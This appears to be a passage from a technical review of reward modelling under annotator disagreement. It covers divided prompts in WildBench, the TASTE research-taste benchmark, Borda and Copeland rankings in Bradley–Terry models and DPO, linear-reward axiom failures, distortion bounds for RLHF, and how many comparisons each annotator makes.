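Most annotators may also have favoured the complying responses, so these figures do not prove that the judge's preferences differ from most people's. But a company might reasonably decide that its model should refuse whenever some users think it should, or ask what an unclear request means rather than guess. An evaluation with this judge would tend to give the model a lower score for either policy.

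Zhang and colleagues therefore propose removing divided prompts from general benchmarks. They tried this on WildBench, which takes its prompts from real conversations with AI models. They trained a model to predict what share of annotators would give a response each helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and calculated

divisiveness = P(score of 1) × P(score of 5)

The score multiplies the share of annotators who would give a response a 1 by the share who would give it a 5. If half would give a 1 and half a 5, the score is 0.25, and if nobody would use one of the two extremes, it is 0. The team averaged each prompt's scores over responses from WildBench's five highest-rated models and read the 50 prompts with the highest averages. In 21 of them the disagreement was over complying or refusing, and in 8 the prompt was ambiguous. WildBench's judge preferred the complying response in all 21 cases. In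 six of the ambiguous cases a model had asked for clarification, and its response lost in five of them.

The formula finds refusals because they get extreme scores. It would miss a response that half of people rate 2 and half rate 4, so it is less suited to disagreements over length and format. The predictor behind it is also weak. On HelpSteer2, when given one pair that strongly divided annotators and one they agreed on, it ranked the first as more divisive about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the divided prompts also means the benchmark no longer measures how a model handles them, so a developer needs another way to check that.

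### Predicting what safety researchers prefer

Expert judgements of research plans are an even harder test, because the experts barely agree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. An AI model wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The process took about 90 hours of researchers' time and produced a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals.

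Before the discussions, researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons, barely better than chance. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs where one researcher, after discussion, had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and reported strong confidence in both scores. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. Scores from researchers outside the discussion favoured the same proposal 77% of the time, but this estimate often compares one person's score for one proposal with another person's score for the other. On the 50 pairs where a single outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

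The filters probably raised agreement more than the discussion did. Across all levels of confidence, agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after. Among strongly confident judgements, it rose from 59% to 68%, but with only 76 comparisons before and 65 after, that rise could easily be due to chance. Requiring a gap of two points raised agreement by about another 15 percentage points.

Baig and colleagues tested 19 AI models, which scored between 41% and 60%, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, and if all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have reached about 60% nearly half the time. Better evidence that Fable 5 has some skill is that its score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score the proposals one at a time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol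 scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

In TASTE, "agreement with humans" means agreement with one confident researcher who had discussed the proposals with a colleague. Here too, a judge could score above the 77% rate at which researchers agree with each other. If two researchers agree on 77% of these pairs and all the pairs are equally hard, a judge that always picked the more popular proposal would score about 87%. The comparison also covers only pairs that the team selected for high agreement. On the full set of proposals, researchers agreed 53% of the time, so they had almost no shared preference for a model to predict.

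The models seem to fall short partly because they apply a different standard from the researchers. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That implies a score of only about 23% on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, and random guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time. The instructions told both researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models' written justifications relied on the question in 42% of same-question pairs, compared with 5% of the others. When the team hid the question, accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Answering the question well is a reasonable criterion for a proposal, but these researchers had agreed to use a different one.

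Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort the disagreements in the recorded discussions by cause. In 17% of cases, one of the researchers had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work. A careful and well-read judge could help with both. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently.

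Experiments can test expectations. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research and let them design experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. The score depended on the results, not on anyone's opinion of the plan. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The models and tasks differ from those in TASTE, so the scores are not comparable. Still, a model can apparently be very good at choosing experiments while models in general remain poor at predicting which plans researchers will like. Experiments of this kind cannot determine how much weight novelty should get relative to tractability.

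### Judges that agree with each other

Automated judges can agree with each other much more than people do. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026), two people and five AI models labeled 90 items, using later papers to judge whether scientists had answered a research question, partly addressed it, posed it independently without resolving it, or ignored it. The two people agreed with a kappa of only 0.17. The leading models agreed with each other at 0.60, but they agreed with the professional annotator, one of the two people, at only 0.17 to 0.26.

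Mao concludes that the fault lay with the categories rather than the judges, because two careful people could not apply them in the same way. The figure for human agreement is rough because it comes from only two people, and the task was to classify what had happened to a question rather than to choose between responses. Still, a developer who tested the models only against each other would have overestimated their reliability about threefold, and the same danger exists with preference data. Mao recommends measuring how well people agree with each other before scoring any judge against them.

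In the 60/40 example, five judges that always pick A agree with each other every time, as do five that always pick B. A developer therefore can't tell from the judges' agreement with each other which group they have, even though the first group agrees with a random person 60% of the time and the second only 40%. This is why adding judges with the same leaning gives less information than adding people. Judges that share a leaning can still be useful for some purposes. Mao's comparisons of question-generation methods came out the same way under three judges, although the absolute rates depended on the labeller.

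Getting consistent labels from an automated judge takes some work. In TASTE, swapping the order of two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders. Once a developer has removed such effects, a judge's labels can be far more consistent than people's. People's choices on the 60/40 pair would teach a reward model a gap of 0.41 between the rewards for A and B. If a judge picks A every time instead, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and the labels contain no record that 40% of people wanted B.

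Different instructions could have produced equally uniform labels for B. A developer might tell the judge to prefer the shorter response, or to favour a refusal whenever a request is contested. In checklists like those in MKA, whoever sets the weights makes much of this choice. The people who write an automated judge's instructions share it with those who trained the judge, since the models in TASTE kept relying on a criterion they were told to ignore.

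## What does one reward model learn from people who disagree?

When people disagree, a reward model learns how often each response beats its alternatives, averaged over people and over the alternatives annotators saw. The resulting ranking can differ from what most people would choose, and adding a third response can reverse the order of two others. These results hold for an idealised model that can give every response any score. Real reward models have less freedom, and some can score response A below response B even when every annotator preferred A.

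### Three answers of different lengths

Suppose annotators compare three good answers to the same question. Answer A is long, B is of medium length and C is a single line. Some 55% of the annotators want detail and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 45% want a short but complete answer, and would rather read a single line than a long answer, so they rank them B, C, A. Annotators always follow their rankings, and the developer collects unlimited judgements, divided equally among the three pairs.

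More than half of people prefer answer A to each alternative in a head-to-head comparison, which makes it the majority winner, or Condorcet winner in voting theory. But a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks B first. With A's score set to 0, the best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C.

| Comparison | Share of people | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
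| B over C | 100% | 82% |

No three scores can reproduce the real percentages. A beats both B and C by 55% to 45%, so its score would have to be log(55/45), or 0.20, higher than each of theirs. B and C would then have equal scores, although everyone prefers B to C. Training produces compromise scores that get all three percentages wrong and rank B above A.

The compromise does get each response's average win rate right. The model predicts that A beats its two alternatives 37% and 73% of the time, which averages to the true figure of 55%. Its averages for B and C, 72.5% and 22.5%, are also correct. This average is the response's Borda score, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative from those it competes with. The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule of this kind in the 18th century.

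### Why the scores follow the Borda ranking

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda score if it has unlimited data and can assign any score to each response. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for a single prompt.

Let P(y over z) be the share of people who prefer response y to response z. The average loss on this pair is

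−P(y over z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(z over y) × log σ(r(z) − r(y))

If r(y) rises slightly, this loss changes at the rate

σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)

which is the predicted share minus the true share. At the best fit, no small change to r(y) can reduce the total loss, so these differences must average zero over all the alternatives z. Therefore

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y over z) = Borda score of y

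It remains to show that a higher Borda score means a higher reward. Write the left-hand side as a function of a score t:

f(t) = average over z of σ(t − r(z))

Every term increases with t, so f does too. The function is also the same for every response if we count y as one of its own alternatives, treating that comparison as a tie, which adds the same amount to both sides. So one response has a higher reward than another if and only if it has a higher Borda score.

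Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

DPO, which trains without a separate reward model, gives the same order. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that, with enough data, DPO raises a response's probability relative to the base model by a larger factor when its Borda score is higher. In the example, DPO would favour B over A, as the reward model does.

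The theorem covers more than differences between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions. In Anthropic's early dataset, for example, people looked for the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. A reward model trained on both kinds of comparison combines the two goals by the same averaging rule, although nobody decided that this was the right way to trade them off.

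The paper gives the example of an assistant that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training then makes the assistant mention the grant less often. This slightly improves its answers for most users, but it deprives the others of information they may need to afford college.

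### The winner depends on the alternatives

Removing C from the example puts A first, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. The only remaining comparison is between A and B, which A wins by 55% to 45%, so the model gives A a lead of 0.20.

C does not even have to disappear. Let c be its share of the responses that the developer samples for comparison. Against an alternative drawn from A and B, A's chance of winning is 0.05 higher than B's, counting ties as half. Against C, it is 0.45 lower, because everyone prefers B to C but only 55% prefer A to C. So

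Borda score of A − Borda score of B = 0.05 × (1 − c) − 0.45 × c = 0.05 − 0.5c

A ranks first if C makes up less than 10% of the sample, and B ranks first if C makes up more. The choice of responses to compare is effectively part of the voting rule, though a developer may see it as a matter of convenience.

Collecting more judgements of the same mix of responses doesn't help. Shirali and colleagues describe a case in which two equally large groups favour different responses and both find a third middling. Raising the third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two responses DPO favours, even with infinite data.

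They also calculated Borda scores from a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The team estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each of the four possible answers. When all four were equally common as alternatives, the second most negative answer had the highest Borda score, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. Shifting a fifth of the weight from some alternatives to others gave a different answer the highest score. The preferences come from real people, but they are about cars rather than AI responses, and the team selected the question to illustrate the problem.

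Language models change the mix of alternatives by themselves, because they tend to produce the same answer in many wordings. Suppose a developer samples eleven responses and gets nine versions of the long answer, one medium answer and one single line (C). C's share is now 1/11, or 9%, so the long answer ranks first, whereas the medium answer ranked first when there was one response of each length. Nine versions of the medium answer would also put the long answer first, because they reduce C's share just as much. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions often reflects how the developer sampled and filtered responses as much as what people prefer.

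Identical copies are easy to merge, but paraphrases are harder to handle. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction from *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) that gives a response less weight in training if many others resemble it. The nine versions of the long answer would then share roughly the weight of a single answer, and B would rank first again. The correction requires a measure of similarity, and people can disagree about which measure to use. Two refusals may look nearly identical to a developer, yet differences between refusals accounted for a fifth of the diverging preferences in MultiPref.

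### Broadly acceptable or merely bland?

The case for the Borda ranking is that it favours responses that most people find acceptable. B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 45% of people. A company that has to give all its users the same answer could reasonably prefer B, even though a narrow majority would choose A.

Critics object that the same tendency rewards blandness. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups reading summaries. One strongly favours long summaries, another strongly favours short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries get the highest Borda score, although no group strongly favours them. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, as the paper assumes, medium summaries score only about 50.3%, compared with 49.8% for each of the others. Whether the bland choice is worse depends on how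 strongly people feel, which their choices may not reveal.

The case for B also depends on what kind of answer C is. A beats B in their direct comparison, so B leads only because it does better against C. That is good evidence of broad appeal if C is an answer that users might really receive. If C is a poor answer that no finished model would produce, everyone's preference for B over C is weak evidence of whether B or A would serve people better.

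Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the rule can give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, supporters of A could pretend to prefer C to B. If more than 35% of the whole population did this, B's Borda score would fall below A's 0.55, and A would rank first. Paid contractors have little reason to organise such a campaign, but users of a public chatbot might if they care about how it handles a political topic.

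### What majority labels change

Many developers replace the individual choices with a majority label before training, which changes the voting rule. In the example, A gets the majority label against both B and C, and B gets it against C, so the labels alone produce the ranking A, B, C. In general, if all pairs are equally common, a reward model trained on such labels ranks responses by how many alternatives they beat by majority vote. Voting theorists call this the Copeland rule.

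Majority labels protect the majority winner, but they record a 55% win and a 100% win in the same way. The Copeland result also assumes that the label matches the majority of the whole population, which is unlikely when a few annotators judge a close pair. If three randomly chosen people compare A and B, at least two of them prefer A with probability

0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 ≈ 0.57

So 43% of the labels for A and B would favour B, and 43% of those for A and C would favour C, while B always beats C. On average, A then wins 57% of its labels and B wins about 71%, so the reward model still ranks B first. For A to come first, it must win more than two-thirds of the labels in each of its comparisons, which takes at least 19 annotators per comparison. With the usual three to five annotators, majority labels remove much of the information about minorities and don't reliably put the majority winner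 first.

Sometimes there is no majority winner. Suppose that some of the people who wanted detail, 10% of the population, now want either a single line or the full story, so they rank the answers C, A, B. Of the rest, 45% still rank them A, B, C and 45% still rank them B, C, A. Now 55% of people prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, and 55% prefer C to A. Every individual has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. This is possible because each majority consists of different people. For example, the 45% who rank B first are part of the majority that prefers C to A, but not the one that prefers A to B.

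A reward model cannot represent such a cycle, because if A scores higher than B, and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C. Trained on the majority labels, it would give all three answers the same score, since each wins one comparison and loses one. The individual choices instead give Borda scores of 0.50 for A, 0.675 for B and 0.325 for C, so B is well ahead despite the cycle.

### Scoring against a unanimous preference

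A reward model that can assign any score to each response never reverses a preference that all annotators share. If all annotators have consistent rankings and prefer response X to response W, then anyone who prefers W to a third response also prefers X to that response. X therefore does at least as well as W against every other response and beats W itself, so it has the higher Borda score.

Real reward models do not have this freedom, because they must also score responses that nobody has compared. They calculate each score from features of the text, so changing one response's score also changes the scores of others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) analyses the simplest case, a linear model, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. This corresponds to training only the last layer of a reward model.

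Such a model can express only some rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a minimal example with three responses that have a single feature, valued 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them in descending order of the feature, and a negative weight ranks them in ascending order. The model cannot express the other four possible rankings, including any that puts the middle response first.

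Ge and colleagues proved that a linear model can give the higher score to a response that every annotator likes less than the alternative, even when the model could represent each annotator's ranking individually. Their proof uses six responses, but the example below shows the effect with four, each scored out of 100 for detail and warmth. Two-thirds of people care only about detail and one-third only about warmth. The last column gives the rewards that best fit their choices when all six possible pairs appear equally often.

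| Response | Detail | Warmth | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 60 | −0.546 |
| X | 1 | 61 | −0.552 |
| Y | 10 | 10 | −0.054 |
| Z | 90 | 0 | 0.329 |

Everyone prefers X to W because X is more detailed and warmer, but the reward model gives W the higher reward. The model learned a weight of about 0.004 for detail and −0.009 for warmth, although nobody in the population dislikes warmth.

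The negative weight comes from the other comparisons. Two-thirds of people prefer Y to W, and two-thirds prefer Z to Y, so the two pairs should have similar gaps in reward. But Y has only 10 more points of detail than W, while Z has 80 more than Y, so no weight on detail alone fits both pairs. A negative weight on warmth fixes this, because W is much warmer than Y and Y is only slightly warmer than Z. It also makes the model rank W just above X, although everyone prefers X. These two differ by only one point on each feature, so the model predicts that X wins 49.9% of the time, and small positive weights would raise this only to just over 50%. Correcting the order would barely reduce the loss on that pair, and it would make the others fit worse.

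*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) describes a reward model trained on conflicting preferences as having a limited budget for its weights. Disagreement stops the weights from growing without limit, because large weights would make the model overconfident about disputed pairs. Comparisons between very different responses, or between types of response that appear often in the data, then have the most influence on how the budget is divided among the weights.

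### How far does the failure reach?

Ge and colleagues' result covers the Bradley–Terry loss and many others. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the proof, but it can be corrected and the theorem stands. Hollender and Kraiczy showed that the same failure occurs when rewards are polynomials of any fixed degree, or neural networks with size-limited weights and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. They conjecture that it also occurs with deeper networks and with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

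These theorems show that the failure can occur, but not that it is common. Hollender and Kraiczy tailored each counterexample to a specific model, and more flexible models require larger counterexamples. For polynomials of degree 10, their construction uses 112 carefully placed responses. The models they study also use fixed features, whereas developers often train a reward model's features along with its last layer. Ge and colleagues stress that their own results are theoretical.

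Unanimity is also rare in a large population, so Hollender and Kraiczy apply the result to the written principles that some developers use to judge responses, treating each principle as a voter. With only two or three principles, one response is often better on all of them. A reward model could still learn to prefer a response that is less helpful and more toxic than another.

Majority labels are only a partial remedy. Ge and colleagues proved that training a linear model on the population's majority labels produces the majority's ranking whenever the model can express it. But any method that uses only the majority label for each pair must sometimes violate a unanimous preference, because a unanimous pair and one that splits 51% to 49% get the same label. Ge and colleagues propose a method that fills the ranking from the top down. At each position, it considers the responses that a linear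 model can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most other responses by majority vote. This preserves both unanimous preferences and majority rankings, provided that a linear model can express each annotator's ranking.

Nasipuri and colleagues dropped that assumption and looked for linear rewards that violate as few unanimous and majority preferences as possible. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, their method violated about 16% fewer of these preferences than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model. Better training can therefore help, but many of the remaining violations may occur because a linear model can't express what people prefer.

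Another remedy is to change the comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that a linear model respects unanimous preferences if the differences between compared responses point equally often in every direction in feature space and all have the same size. In the example with W, X, Y and Z, this would mean counting a one-point difference as heavily as a 90-point one, and collecting far more pairs in which one response is better on both features. Covering all directions is not enough if the sizes vary. A developer can rescale the differences fairly easily, but may need to collect new data to cover the missing directions. Even with both changes, the model may not follow majority preferences.

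### Scores on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues measured how reward models score pairs that divide people. They trained Bradley–Terry models, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. One version learned from the majority label for each pair and the other from every annotator's choice. They then recorded the probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher in each pair held back from training.

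| How annotators judged the pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all choices | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most called it a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverging preferences | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

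The models were almost as confident about divided pairs as about agreed ones, and on MultiPref they were most confident about pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. As with the automated judge that Zhang and colleagues tested, confidence fell only when most annotators had called the pair a tie. Each group has only 69 to 298 pairs, so differences of a few percentage points could be chance. But a model that could detect conflict between annotators should have shown a much larger gap in confidence between agreed and divided pairs.

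Training on every annotator's choice made the models less confident, but no better at distinguishing pairs that divide annotators from pairs on which they agree. On MultiPref, it lowered average confidence by 8 to 14 percentage points for every kind of pair. The resulting 66% is reasonable for divided pairs, since a 3–1 vote would justify 75% and a 2–2 vote 50%, but it is too low for pairs on which nearly everyone agrees. The 80% that came from training on majority labels is too high for divided pairs, since it exceeds what even a 3–1 vote would justify.

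The Bradley–Terry formula does not force this result, because equal scores are the best fit to an evenly split vote if training uses every choice. The models in the experiment had to predict people's choices from the text of new responses, and they apparently did not learn which differences divide people. Some of these differences are obvious, such as when one response is a refusal or is seven times as long as the other. A model may learn that annotators care a great deal about such differences without learning that they disagree about which response is better.

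Zhang and colleagues also trained models on HelpSteer2 to predict the helpfulness scores from 1 to 5. When trained on all the scores, these models predicted an average difference of 0.68 points between two responses when annotators agreed, and 0.57 when their preferences diverged. But when annotators on both sides had significant preferences, the predicted difference was 0.69. A language model trained on these rewards would be pushed towards one side of a sharp dispute about as strongly as towards a response that nearly everyone prefers.

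## What can comparisons not reveal?

A choice between two responses shows which one a person prefers, but not by how much. A developer who wants to maximise people's average satisfaction needs to know both. One comparison per person generally cannot show how strong people's preferences are, even with an unlimited number of people. Repeated comparisons, ratings and response times can, but only under assumptions about how people choose.

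Halpern and colleagues point out that single comparisons cannot distinguish people who are indifferent between two responses from people who are evenly divided over them. If nobody cares whether they get response A or response B, everyone picks at random and about half of the choices go to A. Half also go to A if half of people badly want A and the other half badly want B. The difference matters because either response would be acceptable to the indifferent population, but would disappoint half of the divided one.

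Saravanan and colleagues proved that a "no preference" option reveals how many people are indifferent, but it does not measure how much a preference matters to those who have one.

### A grant that most users would rather not read about

Strength matters most when a minority has far more at stake than the majority, as in the Pell Grant example of Siththaranjan and colleagues. Suppose that 80% of users come from high-income families and lose 0.1 units of satisfaction when a response covers the grant, while the other 20% gain 1. The average change is

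0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12

so covering the grant raises average satisfaction. But if everyone picks the response they prefer, 80% of choices go against it, and a reward model gives the response without the grant a lead of log(80/20), or 1.39.

A better method of learning from the same comparisons could not fix this. If the minority gained only 0.2 instead of 1, the average change would be −0.04, and leaving the grant out would be the better policy. But every person would make the same choice, so any method would give the same answer for both populations and be wrong about one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that for any method that computes scores from such comparisons, there is some population whose average satisfaction ranks the responses differently from the scores.

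They also found a condition under which an ordinary reward model correctly ranks responses by average satisfaction. Each person's satisfaction with a response is the population average plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each, the difference between two deviations is as likely to be positive as negative, so more than half of people prefer the response with the higher average. The grant example violates this condition because people differ far more about the response that covers the grant than about the other one. Disputes over length can violate it too, because someone who loves a long answer may dislike a short one for the same reason, which makes the two deviations dependent.

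Whether the strength of a preference should count is a separate question. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that comparisons give relatively little weight to extreme preferences, which hurts low-income students in this example but can protect everyone else from a small group with extreme demands. Averaging also assumes that one person's unit of satisfaction equals another's, which no choice between two responses can confirm.

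### Unreliable choices carry more information

So far everyone has chosen without error. If people err more often when they care less, their choices do contain some information about strength. Suppose that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model:

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(η × (their satisfaction with A − their satisfaction with B))

Here η is the choice sharpness, which many papers write as β. The table applies this formula to the grant example.

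| Choice sharpness η | Users who lose 0.1 pick the grant | Users who gain 1 pick the grant | Share of all choices for the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 73.1% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 37.8% | 99.3% | 50.1% |
| 10 | 26.9% | almost 100% | 41.5% |
| No errors | 0% | 100% | 20% |

When people's choices are very noisy, most of those choices favour covering the grant, which matches average satisfaction. As people become more reliable, the minority soon picks the grant nearly every time and cannot register its preference any more strongly, while the majority's faint preference keeps gaining influence. More careful annotators agree more often, but in this case their pooled choices are a worse guide to average satisfaction. Halpern and colleagues explain that pooled choices would reveal the average exactly only if the curve linking satisfaction to choice were a straight line, and the logistic curve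 flattens at both ends.

### How much satisfaction can training lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage with a quantity called distortion. The paper scores satisfaction from 0 to 1 and assumes that people choose according to the formula above. For a given population, the ratio of interest is the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction that a training method achieves. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 5 means that some population could have been five times as satisfied on average.

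If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

when there are many possible responses. This is 1.08 for η = 1, 2.5 for η = 5 and 5.0 for η = 10, so for large η it is about η/2.

The proof uses a population whose choices split 50–50 between any two responses. When η = 10, for example, one response, S, can give 31.6% of people a satisfaction of 1, while every other response gives them 0. The remaining 68.4% get 0 from S and 0.1 from each of the others. S has an average satisfaction of 0.316 and each of the others only 0.068, so S is 4.6 times as good. But the comparisons don't reveal which response is S, so a method can only pick at random, and with many responses it will almost always pick the wrong one. Making the majority's preference weaker and the minority smaller brings the ratio up to 5.

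The best possible bound on distortion is about η/2. Nash learning, which trains a model to win comparisons against rival models instead of to earn a high score, achieves it. RLHF has weaker guarantees. Without the penalty for leaving the base model, it selects the response with the highest Borda score, and its distortion for large η is between about η and η²/4. DPO has the same distortion in this analysis.

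With the penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in η. Take η = 10 again and three responses:

| Response | Satisfaction of most people | Satisfaction of 3 people in 10,000 | Chance of beating C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.027% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.035% |
| C | 1 | 0 | – |

C wins almost every comparison, but the tiny minority makes B slightly more likely than A to beat it. If C appears in the comparisons 10,000 times as often as A or B, this small difference determines their order, and the reward model scores B above A even though 73% of choices between A and B favour A. The mistake would be harmless if the trained model could produce C. But suppose that the base model practically never produces C and produces A and B equally often. The penalty then limits the trained model to A and B, and strong optimisation makes it produce B. B's average satisfaction is 0.0003, less than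 1/300 of A's.

### Reading a worst-case result

A distortion of 5 means that users get a fifth of the satisfaction they could have had in the least favourable population that fits the assumptions. It is not a forecast for actual users. The ratio can also be large when the possible gain in satisfaction is small. If the majority in the example with S gets 0.01 from the other responses instead of 0.1, the ratio rises to just under 5, but even the best response gives an average satisfaction of only 0.048.

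The value of η is also hard to establish because satisfaction has no natural unit. If people whose satisfaction with two responses differs by half the scale pick the one they prefer 90% of the time, η is about 4.4 and the lower bound is 2.25.

Losses in a real population can be much smaller than the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, and set other ratings aside to measure satisfaction. With Nash learning, the ratio for the worst-served group averaged 1.28, so that group got roughly 78% of what the best single policy for it would have achieved, though coffee is a much simpler matter than AI responses. Brodkey and colleagues also proved that the loss nearly disappears for a group whose members almost all share a favourite, provided that the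 model can learn to serve that group its favourite.

The bounds are more useful as a warning about data, because they show that adding annotators who each make one comparison will not always solve the problem. The exponential example depends on a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the base model produces. Gölz and colleagues do not settle whether RLHF can perform that badly when the two match. Developers therefore have more reason to worry when the compared responses come from an old model or a competitor's than when they come from the model they are about to train.

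### How many answers from each person?

Papers on richer feedback seem to contradict one another, mostly because they make different assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), states that pairwise comparisons cannot identify different types of annotator, which requires rankings of three or more responses. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average satisfaction, and two are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) proves that no fixed number is always enough, even to rank by the average.

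Ge and colleagues assume that satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features of a response, that everyone's vector of weights has the same length, and that the developer can construct pairs that differ by any combination of features. People then reveal how strong their preferences are through trade-offs. Suppose that responses vary in clarity and in how much they cover the grant. High-income users have weights of −0.1 for the grant and 0.995 for clarity, and low-income users have weights of 1 and 0, so both vectors have length 1. High-income users will accept a response with more about the grant as soon as its advantage in clarity is about a tenth as large as the difference in coverage, which shows how little they mind the extra coverage. To find the average weights, the developer samples pairs evenly in every direction and averages those directions, counting each in proportion to the share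 of people who favour it. The result is proportional to the population's average weights, which include 0.12 for the grant.

The equal-length assumption means that everyone cares the same amount overall. It excludes populations like the one with S, where most people get little from any response. The developer also needs features that capture what people care about, and must be able to vary them freely.

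Even then, one comparison per person reveals only the average. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one response that gives everyone a satisfaction of 2 and another that gives half of people 3 and the rest 1. The averages are equal, but a developer who wants to avoid inequality would choose the first response. Two comparisons from the same person make it possible to distinguish the responses because they show which preferences go together. Ge and colleagues proved that a single graded answer, such as whether a preference is strong, can replace the second comparison. This requires everyone to use the same threshold for "strong" and the developer to control both the size and direction of the difference between responses. Developers who reduce graded answers to wins and losses before training discard this information.

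Aiyer and Shao drop the assumptions about features and allow each person's satisfaction to vary freely between responses and tasks. Their method relies on asking the same person about the same pair several times. The grant example with η = 5 shows why two answers may not be enough. Compare it with its mirror image, in which 80% of users gain 0.1 and 20% lose 1, so that the average change is −0.12:

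| Answers per person | Grant example: all for, all against | Mirror image: all for, all against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| 2 | 31%, 31% | 31%, 31% |
| 3 | 24%, 19% | 19%, 24% |

The populations are practically indistinguishable with one or two answers per person, but a third answer separates them. However many answers each person gives, some other populations will match on all of them and differ only on the next. If p is a person's chance of choosing the grant, then d answers per person reveal only the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d. Average satisfaction depends on the average of log(p / (1 − p)), which no finite number of these averages determines exactly.

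Each extra answer shrinks the possible error by a roughly constant factor, so the number of answers needed per person grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average satisfaction that the developer wants to detect. Halving Δ adds a roughly fixed number of answers. The obvious method, which estimates each person's strength of preference within the possible range and then averages the estimates, can need four times as many answers because the limits of the range bias the estimates of strong preferences.

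Aiyer and Shao also designed a method that stops after a random number of answers and gives more weight to long runs of the same choice. In simulations, it used between 1 and 2.24 answers per person on average, though some people had to give more. The method requires a known η and independent answers, but people who remember their last choice may repeat it. Few existing datasets could support the method. The January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

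Rankings of three are not always necessary, since two comparisons suffice under the assumptions of Ge and colleagues. Someone who picks the best of three responses makes two comparisons at once, so rankings help partly by recording that both came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues describe a result in which best-of-three choices identify almost everything about a population's preferences, under conditions on how satisfaction varies. Shirali and colleagues proved that without information about who made each choice, a broad class of standard estimators cannot reliably measure how much people's strength of preference varies, however large the dataset.

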